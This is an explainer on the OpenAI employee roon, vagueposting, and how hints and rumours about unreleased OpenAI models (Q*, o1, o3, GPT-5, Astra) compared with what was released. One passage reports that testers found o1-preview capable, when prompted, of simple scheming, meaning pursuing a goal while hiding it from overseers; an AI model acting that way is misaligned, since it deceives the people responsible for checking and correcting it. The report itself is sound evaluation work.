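# roon (@tszzl) and cryptic posts about unreleased OpenAI models

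## Who is roon, and what is vagueposting about AI models?

roon is the pen name of the person who writes the X account @tszzl. Readers have long known him as a member of the technical staff at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He posts about AI, technology and spirituality, in a mixture of jokes, aphorisms and serious argument. Vagueposting is the practice of posting something deliberately incomplete, so that readers ask or guess what it means. The two subjects meet because many people on X read roon's posts, and those of others at or near OpenAI, as early news of models that the company has not released. The cases run from Q*, the reported name of an OpenAI research project that became public in November 2023, to the rumours of 2026 about a model named Astra.

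### The account and its author

roon uses a pen name but does not hide his employer. In early 2024 he told readers that one of his remarks should carry extra weight "coming from someone at OpenAI". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes on Substack as thezvi, preserved that exchange in *read the roon* (March 2024) and also described him as a member of OpenAI's technical staff. So did *roon's Heroic Duty* (2024), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that carried his debate with Liron Shapira about whether AI could cause human extinction. The job title is a broad one. Engineers and researchers at AI companies share it, and it does not tell an outsider which projects he has seen.

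His audience is large for someone who writes mostly in fragments. In 2024, Connor Leahy, the founder of the AI company Conjecture and a frequent critic of the big AI labs, put it at "literally hundreds of thousands of people". A long post by Leahy, aimed mainly at roon, drew 450,000 views by Mowshowitz's count.

Whether roon still works at OpenAI is uncertain. On 2 December 2026, a report that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had unfollowed him on X led to guesses that roon had left the company. This is unconfirmed, and an unfollow is weak evidence about anyone's employment. Roon's own words and the podcast's introduction establish only that he worked there in 2024.

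Mowshowitz thinks AI may well kill everyone and would like OpenAI to behave very differently. He still called roon one of the few candidates for a "Worthy Opponent" on whether and how to build more capable AI, because roon engages with the actual questions and plainly values good things over bad ones. He found some of roon's arguments good, some bad and many absurd.

A post by roon about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, prompted the piece. He wrote that things were accelerating, that almost nothing needed to change for AGI to arrive, and that worrying about the date was "idle anxiety". He suggested worrying instead about whether your wife loves you. He added that he, half his colleagues and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "could drop dead and AGI would still happen".

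Several people took this as an insider's account. Tolga Bilge read it as an OpenAI employee admitting that the company had basically no control over the speed of its own technology, and he called on governments to step in. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of such systems, replied that AGI is hardly inevitable because it needs hordes of very expensive engineers and an unrestricted supply of the most complex hardware. Another critic, Simeon, estimated that fewer than 200 people at the forefront were irreplaceable and that OpenAI's lead was more than a year; if so, a single resignation could change when AGI arrives.

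roon then narrowed the claim. His point, he wrote, was that people should be anxious about what they can control, and he told Leahy that Leahy was "obviously not powerless". He also said that when a deployment had worried him he had gone to OpenAI's leadership, and that each time he had been wrong to worry. Mowshowitz accepted the narrow version (do not waste your life fretting over things you cannot affect) and rejected the broad one (nobody can affect this). That seems the right verdict. The broad version does not follow from the narrow one, and roon's own visits to the leadership count against it.

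The exchange also shows how hard roon's posts are to interpret. When Leahy accused him at length of having handed his conscience over to the spirit of San Francisco, roon first responded, "He kinda cooked my ass." Days later he replied with a considered defence of duty, drawing on the *Bhagavad Gita* and Oppenheimer's decision to build the atomic bomb. A reader who sees one post without the thread can't easily tell whether roon was being flippant or serious.

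A commenter on Mowshowitz's article complained that it left out the word "half" from roon's line about dropping dead. The commenter argued that without "half", the line means another company would build AGI if OpenAI vanished, while with it, the line means OpenAI is already so close that the surviving half would finish the job. Either reading is possible, but the second is a substantial claim about unreleased work that a stranger inferred from a single word, when roon had named no model, result or date.

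### How a vaguepost works

Vagueposting is older than the AI boom. NDTV's *Vagueposting* dates "vaguebooking", the writing of cryptic Facebook updates to attract attention, to 2009 and "vagueposting" to 2011. Merriam-Webster's *vaguepost* (2026) dates the word to the mid-2010s at the latest and gives "feeling sad today" as an example. It lists motives ranging from sympathy to publicity, including sparking interest in a product launch. Know Your Meme's *Vagueposting* adds gatekeeping, which means showing readers that an inner circle exists and that they are outside it. Both motives matter for AI companies, which have products to launch and employees who know things the public does not.

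The clearest example of how vagueposting works is a post about a water bottle, not AI. In December 2025, an X user shared an idea for a bottle with an angled mouth. The next day, another user quoted the post and wrote that there was a reason nobody makes bottles like that, but didn't give the reason and didn't know of one. According to The Daily Dot's *Why “vagueposting” exploded on social media* (2026), the second post drew more than 32.6 million views and 168,000 likes, and many X users imitated it for weeks.

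A vaguepost left out information, so readers went to the replies to ask for it, guess at it or mock the people asking. That activity spread the post to more people, who were missing the same information. To explain why it spread, The Daily Dot quotes the director Demi Adejuyigbe, who proposed that X's ranking system counts a click into the replies as engagement. Under this theory, a clear post does worse than a vague one because nobody has a reason to click. This is a user's theory, not X's description of its system, though YPulse's *There’s a new engagement tactic flooding social media* (2026) gives much the same account and adds that some people now vaguepost for money.

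The algorithm can also make an innocent post look like a vaguepost. YPulse notes that some supposed vagueposters are talking to followers who already know the conversation, and that the algorithm then shows the post to strangers who don't. When one X user quoted a line from the television series *Pluribus*, people who had never seen the show angrily demanded an end to vagueposting. So a post's seeming cryptic is poor evidence that its author meant it to be. This is especially relevant to roon, who writes for a group of regulars with many running jokes and whose posts spread far beyond that group.

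He has complained about this himself, writing in 2024 that people "will always think my vague tweets are about agi but they're about love". He also objected to readers who screenshot posts he later deletes and treat the deletion as proof that he leaked something. He says he would not post secrets in the first place, and that he deletes a post when the risk of misunderstanding is high. An employee who had leaked something would have reason to say the same, so his denial does not prove much. But it is also ordinary to delete a post because people are misreading it, and an outsider cannot tell from the deletion alone which explanation is true.

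The AI case differs from the water bottle because OpenAI nearly always has models in development, and some of its employees have used them. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that a smug, unexplained post from one of those employees is about a new model. But that suspicion is too easy to confirm. If an employee writes only "big week" and a model comes out on Thursday, the post looks like a leak. If nothing comes out, the employee may have been talking about moving house, and hardly anyone goes back to check. *In Defense Of "Vaguebooking"*, a BuzzFeed News essay on the Facebook version of the habit, observed that you can screenshot such posts all day and still not pin down their meaning. This vagueness protects the person posting, since nobody can show that a post with no fixed meaning was false or broke a confidence.

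### Five kinds of source

What a hint could be worth depends a good deal on who posted it, and on X the differences blur quickly.

A named employee posts under their own name and verifiably works at the company. Altman, for example, posted a photograph of strawberries in August 2024, after press reports of a project code-named Strawberry. As chief executive, he knows what OpenAI is building, but he also has a strong interest in people being excited about it, so readers have to weigh both.

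A pseudonymous employee posts under a pen name but is credibly known to work at the company, as roon has been. Such an employee has real access, but its extent is unclear. Outsiders can get some idea of what a named researcher works on from that person's published papers, but for a pseudonymous employee they have to rely mostly on the posts.

A self-styled insider is an account that implies inside knowledge of a company without offering proof. A well-known example is Jimmy Apples, an anonymous X account that declared in September 2023 that AGI had "been achieved internally". Such accounts sometimes predict a release correctly. Several correct predictions are a reason to look at the next one, but they do not show whether the author has a contact inside the company, reads public signs well, or makes many guesses and is remembered for the correct ones.

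An aggregator account collects and repeats other people's hints and leaks. The X account Chubby (@kimmonismus), which frequently posts AI news and rumours, does a lot of this. Aggregators spread a claim to more people but add no new evidence, however many of them repeat it. They can also remove the context that marked a post as a joke, so that people see a joke by roon reported as an OpenAI employee hinting at a breakthrough.

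A product leak is a checkable trace of an unreleased product, such as a model name in an app's code. In January 2025 the software engineer Tibor Blaho found hidden shortcuts in ChatGPT's Mac app that mentioned "Operator", and within days OpenAI released a web-browsing agent with that name. Other people can check this kind of evidence by opening the same app, so they don't have to rely on anyone's tone or reputation. But companies rename and abandon products, and a name in the code doesn't show how capable the product is.

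### Why OpenAI is fertile ground

Calvin French-Owen's account of working at OpenAI helps explain why company secrets and employees on social media are such a potent combination there. French-Owen, who had earlier co-founded the data company Segment, was an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025 and published his recollections in July 2025.

He found the company highly secretive and remarkably attentive to X. Thubron's *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession* quotes his line "This company runs on twitter vibes". Secrecy keeps official information scarce, which makes any scrap that might be real more valuable. It also gives employees a reason to post vaguely, because a plain statement about an unreleased model could get them fired, while an ambiguous joke probably won't. Because the company watches X closely, outsiders have reason to think that posts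 there matter, and employees who post there have colleagues in their audience.

Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, quotes French-Owen's comparison of the early organisation to Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb. French-Owen describes a group of scientists at the edge of their field who then accidentally produced the most viral consumer app in history. OpenAI has secrets, as a weapons laboratory does, but it also has fans who care what its engineers are thinking, unlike most users of an ordinary consumer app. It also grew from about 1,000 to 3,000 people in the year or so that French-Owen spent there, which put him among the longest-serving 30% of staff when he left. With more employees, there are more people who might know something, and more whom an outsider could plausibly believe to know something.

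His account is one person's view of about a year at OpenAI, before mid-2025. It is evidence about the conditions in which hints spread, but it does not show that OpenAI plans them or that a given employee who posts something cryptic has a model in mind. Given the company's fondness for X, employees may simply be picking up the habits of a site they spend all day on.

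## What was hinted from Q* to o1, and what did OpenAI release?

The public learned of Q* (pronounced "Q star") on 22 November 2023, when Reuters and The Information published stories about a secret OpenAI research advance by that name. OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November, and he had returned to his job four days later, after most of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit. When the stories appeared, outsiders were still guessing why the board had dismissed him.

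### What the press reported about Q*

Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two unnamed people who said that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before Altman's firing about a discovery that could threaten humanity. In a short technical passage, which AIwire's *Altman Returns Amid Swirl of Questions About Project Q-Star* reproduces, Reuters reported that the new model, given vast computing resources, could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students, which made researchers very optimistic about its future. The Information, which covered the advance but not the letter, wrote that the model could solve maths problems "that it hadn't seen before", as quoted in *The real research behind the wild rumors* (2023).

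GPT-4, OpenAI's best public model at the time, could already do most grade-school maths, so the interest lay in the method. A language model produces text that is plausible given what came before, and a wrong sum can look just as plausible as a right one. If a new technique let a model work out unfamiliar problems reliably, more computing power might let it solve much harder ones, though nobody knew whether it would.

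The letter is the least certain part of the story. Reuters had not seen it, and the staff who supposedly wrote it did not respond to requests for comment. Alex Heath of The Verge cited a source who said that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no role in the firing. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* compared the two accounts and noted that Heath had one source and Reuters had two. But Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* also reported that the board got no letter about Q*. In a Messenger story carried by AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023), two people familiar with the board's thinking also denied that it had received one, and added that it wasn't clear anyone had ever written one. However, Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*,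 relays a Reuters source's claim that a memo to staff from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, acknowledged both the project and a letter.

The project was real. When The Verge asked Altman about the story, he called it an "unfortunate leak", which suggests it was not invented. Two people familiar with the work told The Atlantic that OpenAI had applied the algorithm to maths problems, though they doubted that it was an alarming breakthrough. So by the end of November a careful reader could be fairly sure that Q* existed and did some mathematics, but could not be sure that anyone had warned the board about it. There was no good reason to think it was AGI.

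People online speculated about what Q* was. Some took the Q to stand for Q-learning, an older technique in which a program learns by trial and error how valuable each available action is. A document circulated that purported to be the leaked letter and claimed that Q* would break encryption. In December, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #43*, someone claimed to have faked the Q* letter to force OpenAI to be more transparent (probably meaning this document, since nobody had published the letter Reuters described). Elon Musk linked to another letter, which anonymously accused Altman and Greg Brockman of deceit, and commented that its concerns seemed worth investigating. According to Platformer, the board never received that letter either.

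The better guesses about Q* came from people who focused on the research rather than the drama. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told readers to ignore the flood of nonsense. He wrote that every big lab was working on this sort of thing and that OpenAI had hired Noam Brown, known for AI systems that play poker and the board game Diplomacy, to do it. In a 30 November newsletter, Will Knight (2023) reported a machine-learning scientist's suggestion that Q* might use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make a language model better at reasoning step by step. The scientist had pieced this together from public clues, and it is close to what OpenAI released ten months later.

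### The earlier claim that OpenAI had AGI

Some readers were ready to believe the wilder versions because they had already seen Jimmy Apples's post of 18 September 2023, "AGI has been achieved internally". The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally* recounts that many dismissed this as nonsense until Altman repeated the sentence in a Reddit comment a week later. DailyAI reported that he then edited the comment to say he was "just memeing".

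The dates make it unlikely that Jimmy Apples's September post was a tip about Q*. On 16 November, the day before the board fired him, Altman told a summit in San Francisco that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward", most recently "in the last couple of weeks". Hetzner thought this might refer to Q*. If it did, the advance came well after the September post.

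Jorterder (2023) argued in the LessWrong post *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally* that the account belonged to a credible insider. Readers voted the post down to minus six. A commenter had heard that Jimmy Apples had made correct predictions, which may be true, but a good record on release dates would not support a claim about AGI. Anyone can check a release date within weeks, whereas people do not agree on what would count as AGI, so almost no outcome could disprove the claim. Nothing OpenAI has released since confirms it. Altman's joke added no evidence, though it let people say that OpenAI's chief executive had written the same words.

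### What roon posted in these months

Few of roon's known posts from this period are about an upcoming model, and none can be confidently linked to Q* or Strawberry.

The clearest of roon's posts is a denial. In December 2023, people on X were expecting GPT-4.5, the presumed successor to GPT-4. A supposed leak put its price at six times GPT-4's. Some users thought OpenAI had already launched it in secret, partly because ChatGPT had apparently been calling itself GPT-4.5. roon told them to develop "more resistance to crazy ai hype bros". He wrote that there was "no 4.5", and that if there were, OpenAI would not release it silently and then let it reveal its name. Mowshowitz saw no reason to think roon was bluffing, and Altman explicitly denied the price leak.

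OpenAI did not release GPT-4.5 that month, and a model with that name came out only in February 2025. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI was already using the name internally, but roon's one plain statement about an unreleased model in these months contradicted the rumour and held up.

A second post from the same month is easier to misread. roon was comparing AGI with earlier inventions that had made their owners temporarily rich, and he worried that whoever controlled AGI could keep improving it "til kingdom come". He then wrote, "The events of the last month shook my theology to its core." The events were almost certainly Altman's firing and return. The sentence follows an argument about how to share the wealth and control that superintelligence (AI well beyond the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) would bring, and Mowshowitz answered it as a point about governance. Quoted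 alone, it could easily pass for a hint, because roon worked at OpenAI and the Q* stories had appeared a month earlier.

His 2024 posts offer no more. His post early that year about "idle anxiety" and the coming of AGI named no model. In mid-August, when excitement about Strawberry was near its height, he was arguing that defenders have an advantage over people who make deepfakes. The prediction market *Is any Silly Roon Tweet from 2024 actually cool insider info* resolved to no. After the full version of o1 was released in December 2024, *o1 Turns Pro* quoted a post in which he said plainly that the model was "quite good at programming" and that people should just try it.

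### Strawberries in August 2024

The famous hints of that summer came from Altman, but Reuters had already published the code name Strawberry in July. Reuters, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reported from an internal document that OpenAI wanted the Strawberry models to plan ahead, navigate the internet on their own and carry out "deep research". Reuters also reported that the project had previously been called Q*.

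On 7 August Altman posted a photograph of strawberries growing in planters, captioned "i love summer in the garden". VentureBeat described his followers as giddy with excitement and relayed the guess that Strawberry might be GPT-5. The name was already public, so the picture revealed very little. It suggested that Altman knew about the rumours and was happy to encourage them, but it didn't indicate when a launch would happen.

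Within hours, an anonymous account with strawberry emojis for a name posted about "Level 2", and Altman replied to it. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI Departures and the “Strawberry” Mystery* gives an explanation from the institute's founder, Paul Roetzer. The press had reported in July that OpenAI had a five-level scale for measuring progress towards AGI. Level 1 is a chatbot, and Level 2 is a model that can reason and solve problems as well as a person. In Roetzer's reading, the account was announcing that OpenAI had reached Level 2, and Altman was playing along.

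The account then flooded X with much larger promises. John Herrman collected some of them in New York Magazine's *The AI Guys Are Driving Themselves Mad*: "you're about to taste agi", "the singularity isn't coming. it's here" and "Tonight, we evolve". These are hard to reconcile with the first post, because Level 2 is the second step of five, and somebody who had really seen a Level 2 model would have had no grounds for announcing AGI. But Altman's reply had given the account unearned credibility, and many people kept reading.

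They also tried to work out who was behind it. Some suspected an OpenAI employee, others an AI. Roetzer leaned towards an AI with some human involvement, and also guessed that OpenAI had finished its next model and was deciding when to release it. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, its main model at the time, that same week, and the newsletter AI News wondered whether this was "a sneaky launch of Q*/Strawberry", which it was not. Business Insider compared the scene to pop fandom, where people comb through posts for signs that Beyoncé is about to perform somewhere.

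News reports were a better guide to the release date than the cryptic posts. On 6 September 2024, the newsletter Transformer noted reports that OpenAI had shown Strawberry to national security officials and might release it within a few months. The Neuron then relayed a story from The Information that the model would arrive within two weeks. OpenAI released it on 12 September under the name o1, as Metz (2024) reported in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*.

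### What o1 was and how it worked

o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. The working is called a chain of thought: text in which the model sets out intermediate steps, checks them and sometimes starts again. Earlier models could write out steps too if a user asked, but they were mostly imitating worked solutions that people had written.

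OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning on its own chains of thought. In outline, the model attempts a problem many times, and training rewards the successful attempts, making the model more likely to repeat what it did in them. Mathematics and programming suit this well because a computer can often check the answer. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), an OpenAI talk by three researchers who worked on the model, describes habits that came from this training, such as splitting a hard problem into smaller ones and correcting mistakes along the way. OpenAI did not publish the full training method.

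A made-up example shows why correcting mistakes matters so much. Suppose a solution takes twenty steps, a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one bad step spoils the answer. The model then succeeds only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If it learns to catch and repair half of its errors, each step is right 97.5% of the time and the success rate rises to about 60%. This improvement requires time for the model to check its work, but no additional mathematical knowledge.

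The other important property of o1 was that its accuracy rose with the amount of computing it spent on an answer. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* discusses this finding under the name test-time compute scaling. Until then, OpenAI had improved results mainly by training bigger models on more data. Now it could also let the same model think for longer, although each further gain took several times as much computing as the one before. *OpenAI o1* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) notes that the long chains of thought were hidden, so users waited and paid for thinking they could not read in full.

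*The power of think, then answer* (2024) quotes an OpenAI post saying that GPT-4o had solved 13% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, while the new reasoning model solved 83%. The 83% was the full o1's score, but on 12 September OpenAI released only o1-preview, an earlier and weaker version, and a smaller model called o1-mini. Jason Wei, a named employee, wrote that day that he could not "spill the secret", but that a small model scoring above 60% on that exam was "so good that it's hard to believe", a remark Willison preserved. It reads like a vaguepost, but it includes a number that others could test.

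In comments that Willison collected, the mathematician Terence Tao described trying o1 on harder material. He found that it could reach a correct solution with plenty of hints but did not come up with the key ideas itself. He compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student", and said earlier models were closer to an actually incompetent one.

### How the hints compare with the release

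The main hint, that a reasoning advance was coming, was right. The advance first showed in mathematics, and the Level 2 interpretation from August 2024 fits what o1 could do. Most of the credit belongs to Reuters, The Information and the scientist whom Knight cited. All of this was in print by the time Altman photographed his strawberries, and the strawberry account added only claims that turned out to be false.

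Most of the predicted dates were wrong. Soon after the Q* stories, a user of OpenAI's community forum expected an announcement "before Christmas", but it came the following September. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and regular critic of the AI companies, was more accurate when he wrote that getting Q* into a product within a few months would be extraordinary. The strawberry account posted "Tonight, we evolve" about a month too early.

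The rumours were most wrong about the size of the advance. o1 was a large improvement on problems with checkable answers and a smaller one elsewhere; Sequoia Capital's introduction to its interview acknowledges that it was better at maths than at writing essays. It was not AGI, and in January 2025 Altman was still having to deny that OpenAI had built AGI, as Fortune (2025) reported. The alleged warning of a threat to humanity was slightly closer to the truth, because outside testers did find some cause for concern. Stein-Perlman quotes METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, as saying that it could not confidently put an upper limit on the models' abilities. Apollo Research, another testing group, believed that o1-preview had the basic capabilities for simple scheming, which means pursuing a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. Apollo had prompted the model to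 misbehave, so the finding was about what the model could do rather than what it tended to do. This is a reason for care with later models, but it is far from evidence of a threat to humanity.

Even the code name, Strawberry, misled people. Language models of the time were notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", and a popular theory was that OpenAI had chosen the name as a joke about this, since a model that could reason would count correctly. Noam Brown denied it after the launch, in a post that Willison also saved: "We just chose a random word."

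## How did hints become rumours of superintelligence, and what has happened since?

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024 with a livestream and test results. The results were so good that many people spent the next few weeks guessing what else OpenAI had, and by the middle of January some believed it had already built a superintelligence.

### What OpenAI showed in December 2024

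The most discussed result came from ARC-AGI, a test made of coloured-grid puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o scored only 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. At OpenAI's later prices, the second run cost roughly $4,560 per puzzle, whereas ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. ARC Prize, which runs the test, called the result a genuine breakthrough but did not think o3 was AGI, since it still failed some very easy tasks.

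o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems on which no earlier model had scored more than 2%. A month later Epoch AI, which makes the benchmark, apologised for not being open about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and could see most of the problems, with only a verbal agreement not to train on them. Mowshowitz collected the reactions, many of them angry, in *AI #100* (2025).

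Critics also seized on a note in ARC Prize's report that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set. roon responded with mock horror, "they trained on the train set it's all over now". The joke is fair in that the organisers publish the training set for people to train on, whereas training on the test questions would be cheating. OpenAI had also used only about 300 puzzles. However, ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without that training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped. roon revealed nothing new, because OpenAI had already disclosed the training.

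The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the December one. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI had not trained this version directly on the puzzles, had tuned it for chat, and gave it less computing per answer than the December model used. Even readers who ignored the rumours and relied on the official December results would have expected too much of the released product.

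### January 2025, step by step

In early January, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim beyond that, at superintelligence. Stephen McAleer, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that he missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence".

Both men claimed to know a method, but neither wrote that OpenAI had used it to build anything. Mowshowitz pointed this out in mid-January in *AI #99* (2025), writing that OpenAI's employees were saying they knew how to build superintelligence and soon would, not hinting that they already had it. He also included a joke by Altman that should have tempered expectations. Altman predicted that o3 would stun its users, who ten minutes later would be wondering what was for dinner, and ten minutes after that would be complaining that o3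 was bad and slow and that OpenAI should hurry up with o4.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer whom many people in AI read closely, then offered a theory about the mood at OpenAI. His comment was online by 16 January, when Willison quoted part of it. The theory is based on using a reasoning model's answers as training material. If o1 solves a hard problem after many attempts, OpenAI can cut out the dead ends and keep a clean solution. A new model trained on many such solutions reaches answers more directly, so it can attempt harder problems, and its successes can help train the next model. Gwern suggested that OpenAI people had become "suddenly weirdly, almost euphorically, optimistic" because they were watching this happen. He wrote that they might feel that they had "broken out" and that o4 or o5 would be able to automate AI research.

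The theory is reasonable, but it implies that if a strong model is most valuable for training the next one, the company may never release it. This gave anyone who claimed to know about a secret model a ready explanation for why nobody else had seen it. Gwern did not claim to know about one, and he later added that he did not think OpenAI had achieved AGI or was about to. He also said the method might be a trick that raises benchmark scores once and then stops helping. Many people who shared his comment left out the distinction between feeling close to superintelligence and being close to it.

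That complaint comes from Thane Ruthenis, who pieced together the rest of the episode on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. Two self-styled insiders, "Satoshi" and "Riley Coyote", began to imply that a new model had just finished training and that its abilities had scared OpenAI's researchers. They linked it to Level 4 of the company's five-level scale, the level for AI that can invent things. Then the press reported on GPT-4b micro, a real OpenAI model that designs proteins for turning ordinary cells into stem cells. After that, the insiders described their breakthrough as also concerning health and longevity, but much broader. Because they added this detail after the news came out, the match with GPT-4b micro is poor evidence that they knew anything.

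On 17 January Noam Brown, who had helped create o1, complained of "lots of vague AI hype on social media". He thought there were good reasons for optimism, but wrote that plenty of research problems remained unsolved and that OpenAI had not yet achieved superintelligence.

Two days later the rumour reached the mainstream press. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Coming soon* (2025) reported that in the coming weeks a top company, "possibly OpenAI", would announce a breakthrough in "Ph.D.-level super-agents", meaning AI that carries out complex tasks by itself. It said several OpenAI staff had been telling friends that they were "both jazzed and spooked by recent progress". Altman was due to brief US government officials behind closed doors on 30 January. Axios also warned that the AI world is full of hype and quoted Brown's complaint, but these warnings spread less widely than the claim about super-agents.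 Fortune (2025) called the article "rather breathless" and pointed out that it did not identify the company.

The self-styled insiders became even bolder, claiming that superintelligence was weeks away and that OpenAI was holding back a model named "o4-alpha" until 2026 as part of a master plan. On 20 January Altman wrote that "twitter hype is out of control again" and added, "we are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it". He promised some "very cool stuff" but asked people to cut their expectations by a factor of 100. The insiders' accounts quietened down after that.

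### Who started the rumour?

Ruthenis looked for OpenAI employees discussing the rumour under their own names and found only Brown, who was arguing against it. Ruthenis reasoned that if OpenAI were allowing its staff to talk about a breakthrough, people with confirmed identities would be talking about it too. Only anonymous accounts were doing so, which suggested to Ruthenis that there was no breakthrough.

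Two news reports attribute the rumours more to OpenAI's staff. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, writes that the rumour spread after fans took employees' recent teasers as a sign that OpenAI had reached AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025) describes Brown's post as a direct challenge to statements from inside the company, and cites McAleer's as an example. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, found it odd that a leading lab would report its progress "primarily through vague and oracular X posts".

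OpenAI employees encouraged people to think that superintelligence was near, as Altman's blog post and McAleer's remark show. But the specific story, that OpenAI had finished a model which frightened its makers, came from Satoshi and Riley Coyote, and neither gave any proof of working at OpenAI. Satoshi claimed to be allowed to post company secrets because of blackmail material on senior staff. Riley Coyote suggested that Satoshi was the source, so they count as one source at most. The strawberry account also joined in but added no evidence.

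The Axios report is harder to assess. Its reporters presumably did speak to people who knew OpenAI staff, and it is believable that some of those staff were both excited and frightened a month after o3 was announced. But "spooked by recent progress" describes a feeling, passed from employees to friends to a journalist, without identifying the progress. Mowshowitz also did not accept the government briefing as evidence of a secret advance. A new administration and Congress were arriving and o3 was about to be released, so officials would have needed a briefing anyway.

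Ruthenis's search also missed roon, because he checked accounts with real names and roon does not use one. Gwern later clarified whom he had meant by the euphoric OpenAI people, listing roon, Altman, Brown, Ilya Sutskever, Miles Brundage, Will Bryk and Jimmy Apples, as well as some private conversations. He explicitly excluded Riley Coyote and the strawberry account. Only Altman and roon fit that description well, since Sutskever and Brundage had left OpenAI in 2024, Bryk ran a different company, Jimmy Apples was anonymous, and Brown was soon telling everyone to calm down.

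The roon posts that Mowshowitz preserved that week make bold arguments but don't hint at a model. Roon doubted that a shortage of chips would keep human work valuable for long, since models keep getting smaller and cheaper. He rejected the economist Tyler Cowen's modest forecasts of growth from AI, and wrote that it was better to imagine "a handful of unimaginably bright minds" than a billion middling chatbots. He also thought that people who work with AI comfort themselves by believing that human taste and agency are special, and warned that "we are not blessed for long". That last line is part of an argument that smarter models will need less detailed instructions, which anyone could make without having seen an unreleased model, but somebody who already believed in the secret model could read it as an insider's warning. One person replied to Gwern's comment that roon was "being roon, but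 no more than is usual".

Ruthenis was slightly inclined to think that OpenAI had orchestrated the whole thing. He found the timing suspicious because the anonymous posts, the GPT-4b micro story and the Axios article all appeared within about three days, and he was sure that Axios had coordinated its article with the company. Orchestration seems unlikely, since a journalist can quote what employees tell their friends without the company arranging it, and a company that wanted the rumour to spread would hardly have had its chief executive and one of its best-known researchers deny it within four days. Ruthenis's other explanation, that AI had acquired its own version of the people who promote worthless cryptocurrencies, requires much less planning.

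### What OpenAI released after the rumours

Axios' unnamed sources came closest to being right. OpenAI released Operator, its web-browsing agent, on 23 January. At the briefing a week later, Altman demonstrated an agent due out that quarter, according to an Axios report cited in *The AI Deep State?* (Kyrylenko, 2025). An insider had also told Axios that the new tools would "do deep research at a scale and scope we haven't seen". On 2 February OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that searches the web for several minutes and then writes a report with citations. So a new kind of agent was on the way, and people inside the industry knew roughly what it would do. But Axios' suggestion that such agents could become "a true replacement for human workers" was far too strong for what OpenAI released.

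Nothing that OpenAI released matched the insiders' story. At the end of January it released o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of o3. One satisfied user quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #102* called its highest setting an excellent "buddy" for reading technical papers. The first public model with "o4" in its name, o4-mini, arrived in April 2025 and scored lower than o3 on ARC-AGI. OpenAI could still have kept a much stronger model to itself, since o4-mini is a small one. But the insiders were wrong that superintelligence was weeks away.

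### GPT-5, August 2025

The hints before GPT-5 came from OpenAI itself and were easy to read. On 6 August 2025 the company announced a "LIVE5TREAM" for the next morning. Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*, rising over a planet's horizon. People took the 5 to mean GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August.

The Death Star post was much less informative. Many people took it as a promise of overwhelming power, and a good number of them were disappointed when the model was better than its predecessors but not shockingly so. Some users were angrier about losing GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT and restored for paying customers within days. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), expectations that transformative AI would arrive very soon spread widely through the AI world in early 2025, after o1 and o3, then fell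 back sharply in the second half of the year.

### Astra, summer 2026

By the summer of 2026, rumours about new models spread in a regular pattern, which Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (August 2026) describes. A rumour might start with "leo", a leaker with more than 34,000 followers whom Axios considers reliable. Chubby, the aggregator account, would share it with more than 130,000 followers. Then a writer, investor or chief executive would speculate about it, and other people would respond to the speculation.

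A rumour that spreads this way can still be true. Axios' main example was a claim that Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, was testing a model probably named Fable 5.1 on some users' accounts. *OpenAI launches its most powerful GPT 6 Astra AI* (Sriram, 2026) compares Astra with a model of that name, which Anthropic had already released. Users might have come across the model during testing, so this rumour was closer to a product leak than to a cryptic joke. Axios also lists accounts that specialise in finding such traces, including TestingCatalog and Tibor Blaho, who had found the references to Operator.

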